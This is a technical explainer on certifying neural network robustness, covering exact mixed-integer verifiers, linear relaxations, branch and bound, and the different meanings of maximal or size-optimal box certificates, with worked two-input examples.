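# Hybrid methods for maximal robustness certificates, and why they do not prove optimality

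## What do exact verifiers and relaxations each contribute to a robustness certificate?

A robustness certificate is a region of inputs together with a proof that a neural network classifies every input in that region correctly. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from one it gets right. Attack programs find them easily in many networks, but when a program finds none, a better one might still succeed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, noted that later attacks had defeated several published defences. A proof also covers future attacks, provided they stay inside the region.

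A certificate is more useful when it covers a larger region, so some methods try to make the region as large as possible. They combine an exact search for adversarial examples with a relaxation, a simpler function that stays below the network's margin. The exact search can settle whether a given region contains any adversarial examples, but it gives very little guidance about which region to try next. The relaxation provides that guidance because its slope shows how moving the region's boundaries affects the proof. It also takes little computation, but it often fails to certify regions that contain no adversarial examples.

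### The margin over a region

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features (the brightness of each pixel, say), and computes a score s_k(x) for each class k. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is

f(x) = s_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of s_k(x),

the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. A positive margin means a correct classification. A tie counts as a failure.

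Much of the literature certifies balls, meaning all inputs within a fixed distance of the given one. A box gives each of the d features its own interval, so it has 2d faces, two per feature, that can move separately. (If distance means the largest change to any single feature, the ball is a box with equal sides.) *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) uses the standard criterion that a network is robust on a region, whatever its shape, exactly when the lowest margin in the region is positive. Verification is therefore a minimisation problem. If the minimum is positive, it yields a certificate. Otherwise, the input where it occurs is a counterexample.

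Attack programs use gradient descent for minimisation, but it cannot prove that a region is robust. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) explains that descent stops where the slope vanishes and cannot determine whether a lower point exists elsewhere. A verifier must rule out counterexamples throughout the region. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the region robust or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier's proofs are just as valid, but it may return "unknown" for a region that is robust.

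A network with two inputs is enough to show both kinds at work. Let a and b each range over [0, 1], let the given input be (0, 0), and let the margin be

f(a, b) = 0.2 − a + ReLU(a − b + 0.3),

where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is the most common nonlinear unit in the networks that verifiers handle. Below zero the ReLU is inactive and outputs 0; above zero it is active and passes z through. The inactive case gives a margin of 0.2 − a and the active case gives 0.5 − b, so the whole function equals max(0.2 − a, 0.5 − b). At (0, 0) the margin is 0.5. The network fails exactly when a ≥ 0.2 and b ≥ 0.5 both hold, which is a rectangle in the upper right of the square.

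The box [0, 0.1] × [0, 1], where a can rise to 0.1 and b can take any value from 0 to 1, is robust because a never reaches 0.2. Its lowest margin is 0.1, at a = 0.1 and any b from 0.4 upward. We can't read a real network's failures off a formula like this, so the question is how a verifier finds the 0.1 margin without the formula.

### One yes/no variable per ReLU

If someone fixed the phase of every ReLU in a network, active or inactive, the scores would become linear functions of the input. A linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, would then find the lowest margin quickly. All the difficulty sits in the phases. A mixed-integer program turns them into explicit choices. Suppose that over the region the value z entering some ReLU stays between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues replace y = ReLU(z) with a yes/no variable δ and four inequalities:

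- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the third inequality forces y down to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, which is the inactive phase. When δ = 1, the second and fourth together force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, which is the active phase. The encoding is therefore exact. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign over the region is called stable and needs no δ.

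In the example, z = a − b + 0.3 ranges from −0.7 (at a = 0, b = 1) to 0.4 (at a = 0.1, b = 0), so the single ReLU is unstable and gets one variable, δ. With δ = 0, the solver minimises 0.2 − a and finds 0.1. With δ = 1, it minimises 0.5 − b, but z ≥ 0 requires b ≤ a + 0.3, so b is at most 0.4 and the minimum is again 0.1. Since both minima are positive, the box is certified.

With n unstable ReLUs there are 2ⁿ combinations of phases, so thirty unstable ReLUs give more than a billion. Solvers discard most combinations without examining them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) reports that exact verification is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems widely believed to have no fast solution. The survey also reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can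 guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that exact verification would certify.

The worst case poorly predicts the running time for a particular network, however, because that time depends heavily on how many ReLUs are unstable, which in turn depends on how tight the bounds l and u are. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took about 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed l and u over the entire input space instead of the small region under test, the average search grew from about 2 branching steps to about 650, and the solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds. With tight bounds they verified networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs, a record for complete verifiers at the time, because a large fraction of those units were stable. They also measured one digit classifier's robustness exactly, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images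 and proving that the others had none.

### Two lines in place of a ReLU

A linear relaxation gives up the yes/no variable. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines that are valid for every z from l to u:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free. A program then works backward from the margin to the input, layer by layer. It replaces each ReLU with the lower line if the ReLU's weight in the current expression is positive, and with the upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a single linear function w·x + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. Minimising this function over a box takes no search, because each feature takes its lower bound if its weight is positive and its upper bound if its weight is negative.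 Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the computation needed for the whole procedure to that of one ordinary backward pass for a gradient.

Carrying linear bounds backward gives tighter results than passing intervals forward, because linear bounds preserve the dependencies between quantities. In a toy network from Bunel and colleagues, the output is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie in [−2, 2], and the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 4, so intervals give a lower bound of only −8. The linear upper bound on each ReLU is z/2 + 2, where z is its input. The two values of z are opposites, so they cancel in the sum and leave a lower bound of −4, which is the true minimum.

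Applied to the box [0, 0.1] × [0, 1], the lower line turns the two-input margin into

f(a, b) ≥ 0.2 + 0.3α − (1 − α)·a − α·b.

Neither weight is positive, so the lowest value is at the corner a = 0.1, b = 1, and it equals 0.1 − 0.6α. One early choice makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = 0.4/1.1, or about 0.364, which gives a bound of about −0.118. This negative bound doesn't show whether the network is robust, even though the real margin never falls below 0.1 in the box. Setting α = 0 gives the exact bound of 0.1, so changing only the slope of the lower line changes the result from "unknown" to "robust".

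*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a framework that allows each neuron its own pair of lines. The parallel-line method, Fast-Lin, is a special case of CROWN, and choosing the lines adaptively gives larger certified regions. A common rule, which the DeepPoly verifier also follows, is to take slope 0 or slope 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines. Here the ReLU's input reaches further below zero (0.7) than above it (0.4), so the rule picks slope 0 and the proof succeeds. The later verifier α,β-CROWN instead improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

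The example makes relaxations look better than they are, because its only ReLU has a positive weight. Only the lower line then matters, and for any box starting at (0, 0) the better of the slopes 0 and 1 gives the exact minimum. Negative weights bring in the upper line, whose slope is fixed. Troxell and colleagues build test networks around this weakness, using pairs of ReLUs with the same input and different offsets. For example, ReLU(s + 0.2) − ReLU(s), with s between −1 and 1, is never negative, but a relaxation that bounds the two terms separately gives a lower bound of at most −0.4, whatever slope it uses. If the margin is this difference plus 0.1, the network is robust, but the relaxation's lower bound on the margin is at most −0.3.

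### Which answer has a slope

Suppose the upper faces of the box are movable, so that the region is [0, A] × [0, B]. As long as the ReLU stays unstable, the relaxation's bound is

0.2 + 0.3α − (1 − α)·A − α·B.

This is a formula in A and B, and its derivatives for a fixed slope are −(1 − α) and −α. At α = 0 they are −1 and 0, so moving the face of a outward reduces the margin by the same amount, while moving the face of b outward leaves it unchanged. In a large network the formula is too long to write down, but it still consists of additions, multiplications, divisions, and maxima and minima of two numbers. Standard software can differentiate it automatically, including how l, u and any slope computed from them change with the box. The derivative fails to exist only at isolated kinks, such as where a ReLU becomes stable. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the bound propagation in α,β-CROWN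 as "fully differentiable".

Certified training already puts a relaxation's bound into the training loss and uses its gradient to adjust the network's weights (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). The same method can keep the weights fixed and adjust the faces instead. Among earlier training schemes, the loosest relaxations produced the best networks, apparently because their bounds vary more smoothly. So the relaxation that proves the most need not have the most useful gradient, though this result about weights may not carry over to faces.

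An exact verifier's verdict has no useful slope. With B = 1, the answer is "robust" for every A below 0.2 and "not robust" from 0.2 on, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The exact minimum margin, which equals max(0.2 − A, 0.5 − B) in the example, does have a slope almost everywhere, but a verifier does not produce that expression. It searches through cases, discards most of them, and returns a number or a verdict, with a counterexample if there is one. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) attributes the obstacle to the yes/no variables, because requiring whole-number solutions rules out gradient methods.

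### Branch and bound

Most strong complete verifiers now use relaxations inside an exact search, in a scheme called branch and bound. The verifier uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If the bound is positive, the region is robust. If the verifier finds an input in the region with a margin of zero or less, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region into smaller problems, on which the relaxation is tighter, and repeats. Once every remaining piece has a positive bound, the verifier has proved the original region robust.

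The parallel lines that failed on the example box succeed after one split, which gives a positive bound on each half. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a rule that splits the feature with the largest product of its weight in the linear bound and the width of its interval. That product is about 0.06 for a and 0.36 for b, so the verifier splits b's interval in half. On the lower half, with b up to 0.5, the new parallel slope is 2/3 and the bound is about 0.033. On the upper half, the ReLU's input is always negative, so the unit is stable and the bound is exactly 0.1.

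Splitting the input region works poorly when there are thousands of inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that splitting a ReLU into its two phases is far more efficient in that case. In the active phase of the example, the margin is 0.5 − b, which falls to −0.5 over the full box. The proof therefore also needs the split's condition, a − b + 0.3 ≥ 0, which keeps b at 0.4 or below and raises the bound to 0.1. In α,β-CROWN, the β variables carry such conditions through the propagation. The same kind of split also tightens the bound for the pair of ReLUs above. For s ≤ 0 the second term vanishes and the difference is at least 0, and for s ≥ 0 the difference is exactly 0.2. Once every phase in a piece is fixed, the margin there is linear and needs no approximation, so the search must end after at most 2ⁿ pieces.

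Splits become hard to handle when there are many of them. Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on 46 convolutional networks built from such pairs, all provably robust, with ten minutes for each. The best two verifiers proved 36 of them robust.

### What size of network this reaches

The yearly verification competition is the best public record. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition ranked thirteen tools on 30 benchmarks. The networks in the first three rows below date from the 2022 competition, so their sizes describe 2025 about as well as 2026. The fourth row is a benchmark new in 2026. The counts, from Ladner and colleagues, are the best tool's results on each benchmark. An instance is settled if the tool found a proof or a counterexample.

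| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| Certified-training networks, hard cases | not listed | 38 of 60 |

The first row makes verifiers look more capable than they are. It covers only eighteen VGG-16 instances, and some of them let only a single pixel change, though others let all 150,528 change. The residual-network rows understate what verifiers can do, because the benchmark's designers removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove and set a limit of 100 seconds for each remaining one. Troxell and colleagues' figure for current verifiers, "millions of parameters", seems a fair summary for image classifiers and small perturbations.

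Parameter count only partly predicts how hard a network is to verify. On two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123 of 200 instances, while ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. Training also matters a great deal. De Palma writes that networks trained only against attack programs still cannot be verified in any reasonable time, however well they resist actual attacks. Even on six networks trained with verification in mind (the last row of the table), α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% in one setting but barely changed it in another with larger perturbations, from 1.34% to 1.32%.

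## What does it mean for a certificate to be maximal?

Papers on certified regions use "maximal" for three claims. The first is that a region of fixed shape, such as a ball, has the largest possible radius. The second is that no larger robust region of the same kind contains the region, which makes it inclusion-maximal. The third is that the region is at least as large, by some stated measure, as every other robust region of the same kind around the input, which makes it size-optimal. The three claims are equivalent for balls but not for boxes, since a box can be proved inclusion-maximal and still be far from size-optimal.

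### One radius or 2d faces

Balls around the same input are nested in order of radius, so every ball smaller than a robust one is also robust. A binary search can therefore find the largest robust radius. It repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, discarding the smaller radii if that ball is robust and the larger ones if it contains a counterexample. Ten tests narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand.

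The drawback of this simplicity is that the nearest failure in any direction limits the ball in every direction. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra et al., 2021) calls such certificates "worst-case" for this reason. Take the network from the previous section, with margin max(0.2 − a, 0.5 − b), and again measure distance by the largest change to any feature. The ball of radius r around the input (0, 0) is the square [0, r] × [0, r], since the input domain cuts off the rest. This square is robust for every r below 0.5, but at r = 0.5 it includes the counterexample (0.5, 0.5). The network is right for every value of a as long as b stays below 0.5, so the square could be extended to a = 1, which means that the largest ball is not an inclusion-maximal box.

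The phrase "of the same kind" therefore matters in any claim of maximality, even when comparing two kinds of box. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) gives each feature its own width but keeps the input at the centre. Suppose a feature has the value 0.5, may range from 0 to 1, and causes a failure from 0.6 upward. A centred interval cannot extend below 0.4, although no failure occurs there. If its two ends can be set independently, the interval can extend down to 0.

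### Two maximal boxes in one network

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, set the problem for boxes with free faces. They look for a box around the input that meets three conditions:

1. The network is robust on the box.
2. The network is not robust on any box that expands it.
3. The box has the largest p-norm among the boxes that meet the other two conditions.

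The norm applies to the list of interval widths. With p = 1, the only case their program supports, it is the sum of the widths.

For most size measures, a size-optimal box, meaning the largest of all robust boxes, is also inclusion-maximal, meaning that no other robust box contains it. This is true of any strictly increasing measure, which is one that rises whenever some face of the box moves outward and none moves inward. If another robust box contained the size-optimal one, it would be larger by that measure, so the original box would not be size-optimal.

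The two-input network is a counterexample to the converse. Every box around (0, 0) has the form [0, A] × [0, B], and it is robust exactly when A < 0.2 or B < 0.5. Pushing the faces toward their limits gives two boxes that cannot grow, listed here with the largest ball for comparison.

| Region, in the limit | a up to | b up to | Summed width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow in a | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
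| Narrow in b | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest ball | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Neither box contains the other, and every robust box around the input fits inside one of them, so both are inclusion-maximal. Only the box narrow in b is size-optimal. The box narrow in a has less area than the plain ball, even though the ball is not inclusion-maximal.

The missing 0.3 of summed width is a search gap, meaning size lost because the search stopped at one maximal region while a larger one existed elsewhere. A more precise verifier would not recover it, because the calculation above already uses the exact margin. A longer search would not recover it either if it only moved faces outward. To get from the small box to the large one through robust boxes, the search must move the face of b inward below 0.5 before it can move the face of a past 0.2, and at that point the summed width is at most 0.7.

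The gap between maximal boxes can be much larger than this. Suppose an all-black image has 784 pixels, each ranging from 0 to 1, and a network fails exactly when the first pixel and at least one other both reach 0.01. (A ReLU network can compute such a margin.) One maximal box lets the first pixel take any value and keeps the other 783 below 0.01, which gives a summed width of about 8.8. Another keeps the first pixel below 0.01 and lets the rest take any value, which gives about 783, nearly ninety times as much. The number of maximal boxes can also be enormous. If the 784 inputs form 392 pairs, and the network fails as soon as any pair fails in the way a and b do, there are 2³⁹² maximal boxes, one for each way of choosing which member of every pair to restrict.

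In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) use "maximal" for inclusion-maximal and "maximum" for size-optimal. An input can have one maximal box or several. Their toy classifier reports a high risk of disease when age is at least 60 and weight is at least 80. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85, the inputs that get the same answer form a box, so that box is the only maximal one. A patient aged 50 who weighs 70 is classified as low risk and has two maximal boxes: all ages below 60 with any weight, and all weights below 80 with any age.

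Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's formal problem requires a size-optimal box. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a robust box maximal if expanding any of its intervals would bring in an adversarial example. This is inclusion-maximality, a weaker property. Their correctness theorem for MaRVeL, the search program they introduce, guarantees only inclusion-maximality, and only under several conditions.

### Why maximality needs a tolerance

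If the definition is read literally, even the weaker property is unattainable for nearly every network. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen require a strictly positive margin and define boxes to include their faces, so a robust box can always grow a little unless it already fills the input domain.

The proof uses a bound on how fast a ReLU network's margin can change. For some constant L, if no feature changes by more than t, the margin changes by at most L·t. Because the margin is continuous and the box includes its faces, the margin has a lowest value m at some input in the box, and m is positive because the box is robust. If we move every face outward by some positive t smaller than m/L, stopping at the edge of the domain, each input in the new box lies within t of an input in the old one. Its margin is therefore at least m − L·t, which is still positive, so the new box is robust and strictly contains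 the old one.

In the two-input network, L is 1. The box [0, 0.1] × [0, 1] has a lowest margin of 0.1, so the face of a can move out by any amount below 0.1. If it moves to 0.15, the lowest margin is 0.05 and the face can move again. It can get arbitrarily close to 0.2, but it has no last position because there is no largest number below 0.2.

One fix is to count ties as robust. The closed box [0, 0.2] × [0, 1] then qualifies, and no larger box containing it does. A largest robust box also exists, because the limit of a sequence of robust boxes is now robust. But at a = 0.2, b = 1 the network gives two classes the same score, so its answer depends on how the software breaks ties. Liu and colleagues avoid this by requiring the margin to be at least a small positive constant. With a constant of 0.01, the two boxes in the example stop at exactly a = 0.19 and b = 0.49, which makes them slightly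 smaller than they could be but keeps ties out of them.

The other repair keeps the strict inequality and adds a tolerance τ. A robust box is maximal to tolerance τ if moving any one face outward by τ, or to the edge of the domain if that is nearer, makes the box include a counterexample. Faces already at the edge are exempt. One test per face also covers all larger moves, since a bigger box still contains the counterexample, but it doesn't determine whether smaller moves would include one.

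*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows the tolerance clearly. A program grades students by a score, which is the larger of a project mark and a weighted sum of quiz (0.3), exam (0.6) and homework (0.1) marks. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 10 in the exam, 8 for the project and 5 in the quiz. If the homework mark may be anything up to 10, the grade stays at B as long as the quiz mark is below about 6.67. At that limit, a homework mark of 10 brings the score to exactly 9, which earns an A. The search raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2 and stops at 6.6, because 6.8 fails. Going up, the project mark stops at 8.8, because its limit of 9 would earn an A. Going down, it reaches its limit of exactly 7, because a score of 7 still earns a B. Whether a face can lie exactly on its limit therefore depends on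 which class the score at that limit belongs to.

Tree-based classifiers don't have this problem. They compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, and their outputs change only at those thresholds rather than gradually approaching a tie, so a search can step from one threshold to the next without missing anything. For neural networks, some tolerance is unavoidable under the strict rule. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) place each face a small ε short of the nearest counterexample and call the result exact "up to an imprecision of ε". Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's theorem assumes that the search takes "small" steps but doesn't give a number. A claim that a box is maximal means little unless the reader knows how far each face would have to move before the claim applies.

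### Testing each face once

Every subset of a robust region is robust, because a margin that is positive everywhere in the region is positive everywhere in any part of it. Checking maximality therefore takes much less computation than it first appears.

A larger box can push out any combination of the 2d faces, and there are 2²ᵈ − 1 combinations, but testing each face alone is enough. Suppose that moving each face out alone by τ brings in a counterexample. Any larger box in which at least one face has moved by τ or more contains the box in which only that face has moved, by exactly τ. It therefore contains the same counterexample and is not robust. For a 784-pixel image, the test takes 1,568 queries to a complete verifier, or fewer if some faces are already at the edge of the domain.

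By the same argument, two definitions of "maximal" in the literature are equivalent. In their 2023 paper, Izza and colleagues call a region maximal if no single feature's set of values can grow, while the 2025 paper requires that no valid region strictly contain it. Any larger valid region would include a valid one in which only one feature's set of values had grown.

Building a maximal box takes only one pass over the faces, in any order. The procedure starts with a box containing only the input. It moves each face outward in turn, in steps of τ, until the next step would bring in a counterexample or the face reaches the edge of the domain. No face needs to be revisited. If a counterexample stopped a face, extending the box at that time by one more step at that face would have included the counterexample. The other faces only move outward afterwards, so extending the final box by the same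 step would still include it.

Binary search finds each stopping point quickly, because once a face has moved too far, moving it further can't make the box robust again. With pixels between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, ten verifier queries per face are enough, or 15,680 for the image. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image on handwritten digits, and at that speed the search would take about fifteen hours. It would probably take longer, since their figure is for small balls, and wide boxes leave more ReLUs unstable.

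The order in which a pass moves the faces doesn't affect whether the box is maximal, but it determines which maximal box results. In the two-input network, moving the face of a first takes it to 1, since b is still at 0 and the margin never drops below 0.5. The face of b then stops just short of 0.5, which gives the larger box. If the face of b moves first, it reaches 1, and the face of a then stops below 0.2. Growing the features more evenly can help. If an initial pass moves each face only a quarter of the way it could go, and a further pass moves each as far as it can go, both orders end at the larger box.

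Rocha Filho and colleagues tested this idea on 12 small datasets. They call their boxes explanations because the prediction cannot change inside a box, so a user can see which feature values were enough to produce it. One of their methods pushes each feature all the way in turn, and the other makes a partial pass first. Both end with boxes that cannot grow by more than ε, so any difference between them comes from the choice among maximal boxes. For a network trained to classify banknotes, the partial pass raised the average number of data points inside the box from about 25 to 34. The largest relative gain was 73%, on a dataset of glass samples, but there the average rose only from 1.46 points to 2.52, and one of those points is the input itself. On the datasets with 13 or more features, the partial pass made almost no difference. In one set of tests with a linear classifier, it covered fewer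 points for 89 inputs and more for 60. Growing the box evenly therefore seems a sensible default, but it isn't guaranteed to cover more points.

### The choice of size measure

"Size-optimal" has a meaning only once a measure of size is specified. In the two-input network, the same box is largest by both summed width and area, but this is not true of every network. Consider a network that fails when b reaches 0.5, and also when b reaches 0.01 while a is 0.5 or more. Its two maximal boxes around (0, 0) have widths (1, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5) in the limit. The long thin box is larger by summed width, 1.01 to 1.00, but the square is larger by area, 0.25 to 0.01. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another only if its region strictly contains the other's. Neither box contains the other, so by their rule neither is superior.

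In the sum, a given amount of width counts the same wherever it falls, so a box can make up for a nearly frozen feature by having a wider interval for another. Higher norms favour long thin boxes more strongly. With p = 2 the scores are about 1.00 and 0.71, and as p grows only the widest interval counts. The product favours balanced boxes, because halving one width cancels the gain from doubling another. Liu and colleagues maximise the product by maximising its logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of the widths. The slope of log w is 1/w, so a gradient step on this measure widens the narrowest intervals most, while a step on the plain sum widens all of them equally. Even so, they point out that a larger volume does not mean a wider interval for every feature, because some intervals grow at the expense of others.

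Raw volume is a poor number to report in high dimensions. Widening each of 784 intervals by 1% multiplies the volume by about 2,400. Liu and colleagues therefore report the geometric mean of the widths, which rises by the same 1%, and Eiras and colleagues use a similar measure for ellipsoids, which they call a proxy radius. The volume is also zero if even one feature is fixed, so widening the other intervals doesn't increase it. This cannot affect the optimum as long as some robust box has a positive volume.

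The choice of units can also change which box has the larger summed width. If someone records b in units ten times smaller, the widths above become (1, 0.1) and (0.5, 5), and the square now has the larger sum. Both areas grow tenfold, so ranking by product gives the same order as before. Units matter little for images, since all pixels share a scale. For tables that mix ages, weights and incomes, a summed width depends on how the analyst scaled the columns.

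Rocha Filho and colleagues measure a box by the number of data points inside it as well as by its mean width. The count comes closer to what a user of the certificate may care about, but it does not rise when a face of the box moves outward through empty space. It is therefore not strictly increasing, and a box with the highest possible count may still have room to grow, so the separate requirement that the box be unextendable is no longer redundant.

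The choice also affects comparisons between methods. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen maximise the sum of the widths and score every method by average width, including Liu and colleagues' method, which maximises the product. Part of any difference in average width between the two methods may therefore come from their different objectives.

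## When does finding the nearest adversarial example settle the question?

Finding the nearest adversarial example settles the question for a ball with a fixed centre, because only the radius can vary. Let r* be the distance from the given input to the nearest input that the network gets wrong. Any ball with a radius smaller than r* is robust because it contains no failures, while any ball of radius r* or more contains that nearest failure. Finding r* therefore determines which balls around the input are robust, so the search gap that affects boxes with independent faces cannot arise.

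A proof that the ball of radius t is robust gives a lower bound, showing that r* is greater than t, and a counterexample at distance t gives an upper bound, showing that r* is at most t. In the earlier two-input network, the margin is max(0.2 − a, 0.5 − b), the centre is (0, 0), and distance is the largest change to any feature. The input (0.2, 0.5) fails at distance 0.5. If a verifier then proves the ball of radius 0.499 robust, r* is known to within 0.001. Methods differ in which bound they report as the radius, and this determines what happens when they stop early or make a mistake.

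### Two ways to compute the radius

Binary search with a complete verifier uses both bounds. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,000 handwritten digits with the verifier Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. At a precision of 0.001, the search finished in time for only 160 digits, although the network had just two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs.

The queries probably become harder as the search narrows. Near r*, the lowest margin in the ball is close to zero, so a relaxation has almost no room for error. Troxell and colleagues built 31 test cases with radii just below the exact value. The best of the five verifiers they tested solved 27, and α,β-CROWN solved 19.

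A verifier normally starts each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues instead recorded the combinations of ReLU phases that Marabou had ruled out. If no failing input in a large ball produces a certain combination, none in a smaller ball inside it does either, so later queries on smaller balls can skip that combination. The reverse doesn't hold, so a query can reuse only combinations ruled out at larger radii. Reusing these records raised the number of finished digits from 160 to 185 and cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

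With an incomplete verifier, the same search gives a weaker result. The procedure in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts at a radius of 0.01, doubles it until a proof fails, and then bisects. A failed proof lowers the upper end of the search interval whether or not a counterexample exists. The returned radius is valid, but the upper end is the smallest tested radius that the verifier could not prove. The true r* may be well above the upper end, by a relaxation gap of unknown size.

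The other approach minimises the distance itself. For each rival class k, a solver uses the mixed-integer encoding of the ReLUs to find the input x closest to the centre at which s_k(x) ≥ s_y(x). The smallest of these distances is r*. With ten classes this takes nine programs, and Troxell and colleagues computed their exact radii this way. Throughout the search, the solver keeps the nearest counterexample found so far and a distance within which it has ruled counterexamples out. If it stops early, that distance is still a valid radius.

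### A lower bound that grows until it is exact

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, an algorithm that finds r* by working outward from the input. A ReLU network divides the input space into cells with flat sides. Within a cell, every ReLU keeps the same phase, so the scores are linear. Crossing from one cell into the next normally changes the phase of exactly one ReLU.

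GeoCert starts with the cell that contains the input, computes the distance from the input to each of the cell's sides, and puts the sides in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the nearest side from the queue. If the classification changes at that side, the search ends and the distance to that side is r*. Otherwise GeoCert enters the cell beyond it and adds that cell's sides to the queue.

In the two-input network, (0, 0) lies in the cell where the ReLU is active. The relevant sides of that cell are the line b = a + 0.3, where the ReLU switches off, at distance 0.3, and the decision boundary b = 0.5, at distance 0.5. GeoCert crosses the nearer side into the inactive cell and finds another piece of decision boundary, a = 0.2, whose closest point, (0.2, 0.5), is also at distance 0.5. The next side in the queue is therefore a decision boundary, and r* is 0.5. Before that last step, 0.3 was already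 a valid radius, because GeoCert had searched every cell that comes within 0.3 of the input and found no failure that close.

The amount of computation depends on how many cells the ball of radius r* touches. To avoid visiting them all, Jordan and colleagues use a bound L on how fast the correct class's lead over each rival can shrink. They add lead/L, minimised over the rivals, to each distance in the queue. A side where the lead is large then moves back in the queue, since it must be far from any failure. This also gives a first bound on the radius before the search begins. In the two-input network, the starting lead is 0.5 and L is 1, so the first bound is 0.5, which is exact. On real networks, the available values of L are too high, so the first bound is looser. For one network with 70 ReLUs, the first bound averaged 0.136 over 128 images, against an exact average of 0.191.

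Integer programming found the same exact radii faster, averaging 0.95 seconds against GeoCert's 1.30 on that network and 0.69 against 4.03 on one with 40 ReLUs. GeoCert does better when neither method can finish, though the test that showed this was tilted in its favor. Jordan and colleagues gave each method five minutes per image on a differently trained network with 60 ReLUs, and GeoCert proved a larger radius for all five images they list, for instance 2.251 against 2.0. The integer program tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported 2.251 even if it had been able to prove it.

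### Brightness, contrast and hue

These exact methods work on networks with tens or hundreds of ReLUs. Varying a single property of the image, such as its brightness, is another way to keep the problem one-dimensional. The region is then every version of the image from the original up to a change of size D. These regions are nested like balls, so the smallest change that causes a failure plays the role of r*. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) applies this idea to networks with up to 600,000 neurons. Its program, VeeP, moves along the range and uses an incomplete verifier to prove one short stretch at a time.

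A stretch that is too long makes the proof fail, and one that is too short wastes time. VeeP therefore predicts a good length δ by fitting two curves to its most recent steps:

- the proved lower bound on the margin, modelled as A + B·exp(C·δ)
- the length proved per second, modelled as K·δ·exp(−β·δ), which peaks at δ = 1/β

VeeP picks the fastest length for which the first curve is still positive. In one run on an ImageNet photograph, the first two stretches had preset lengths of 0.0001 and 0.001, and VeeP predicted 0.0028 for the third. If a stretch fails, VeeP tries a shorter one, and it stops when a stretch of 0.00001 fails.

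Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call the result "precise" up to that smallest length. Their theorem proves that the returned range is robust, but they explicitly assume that a counterexample lies just beyond its end. The assumption can be false because an incomplete verifier can fail on a very short stretch that contains no counterexample, for instance where the margin is positive but tiny.

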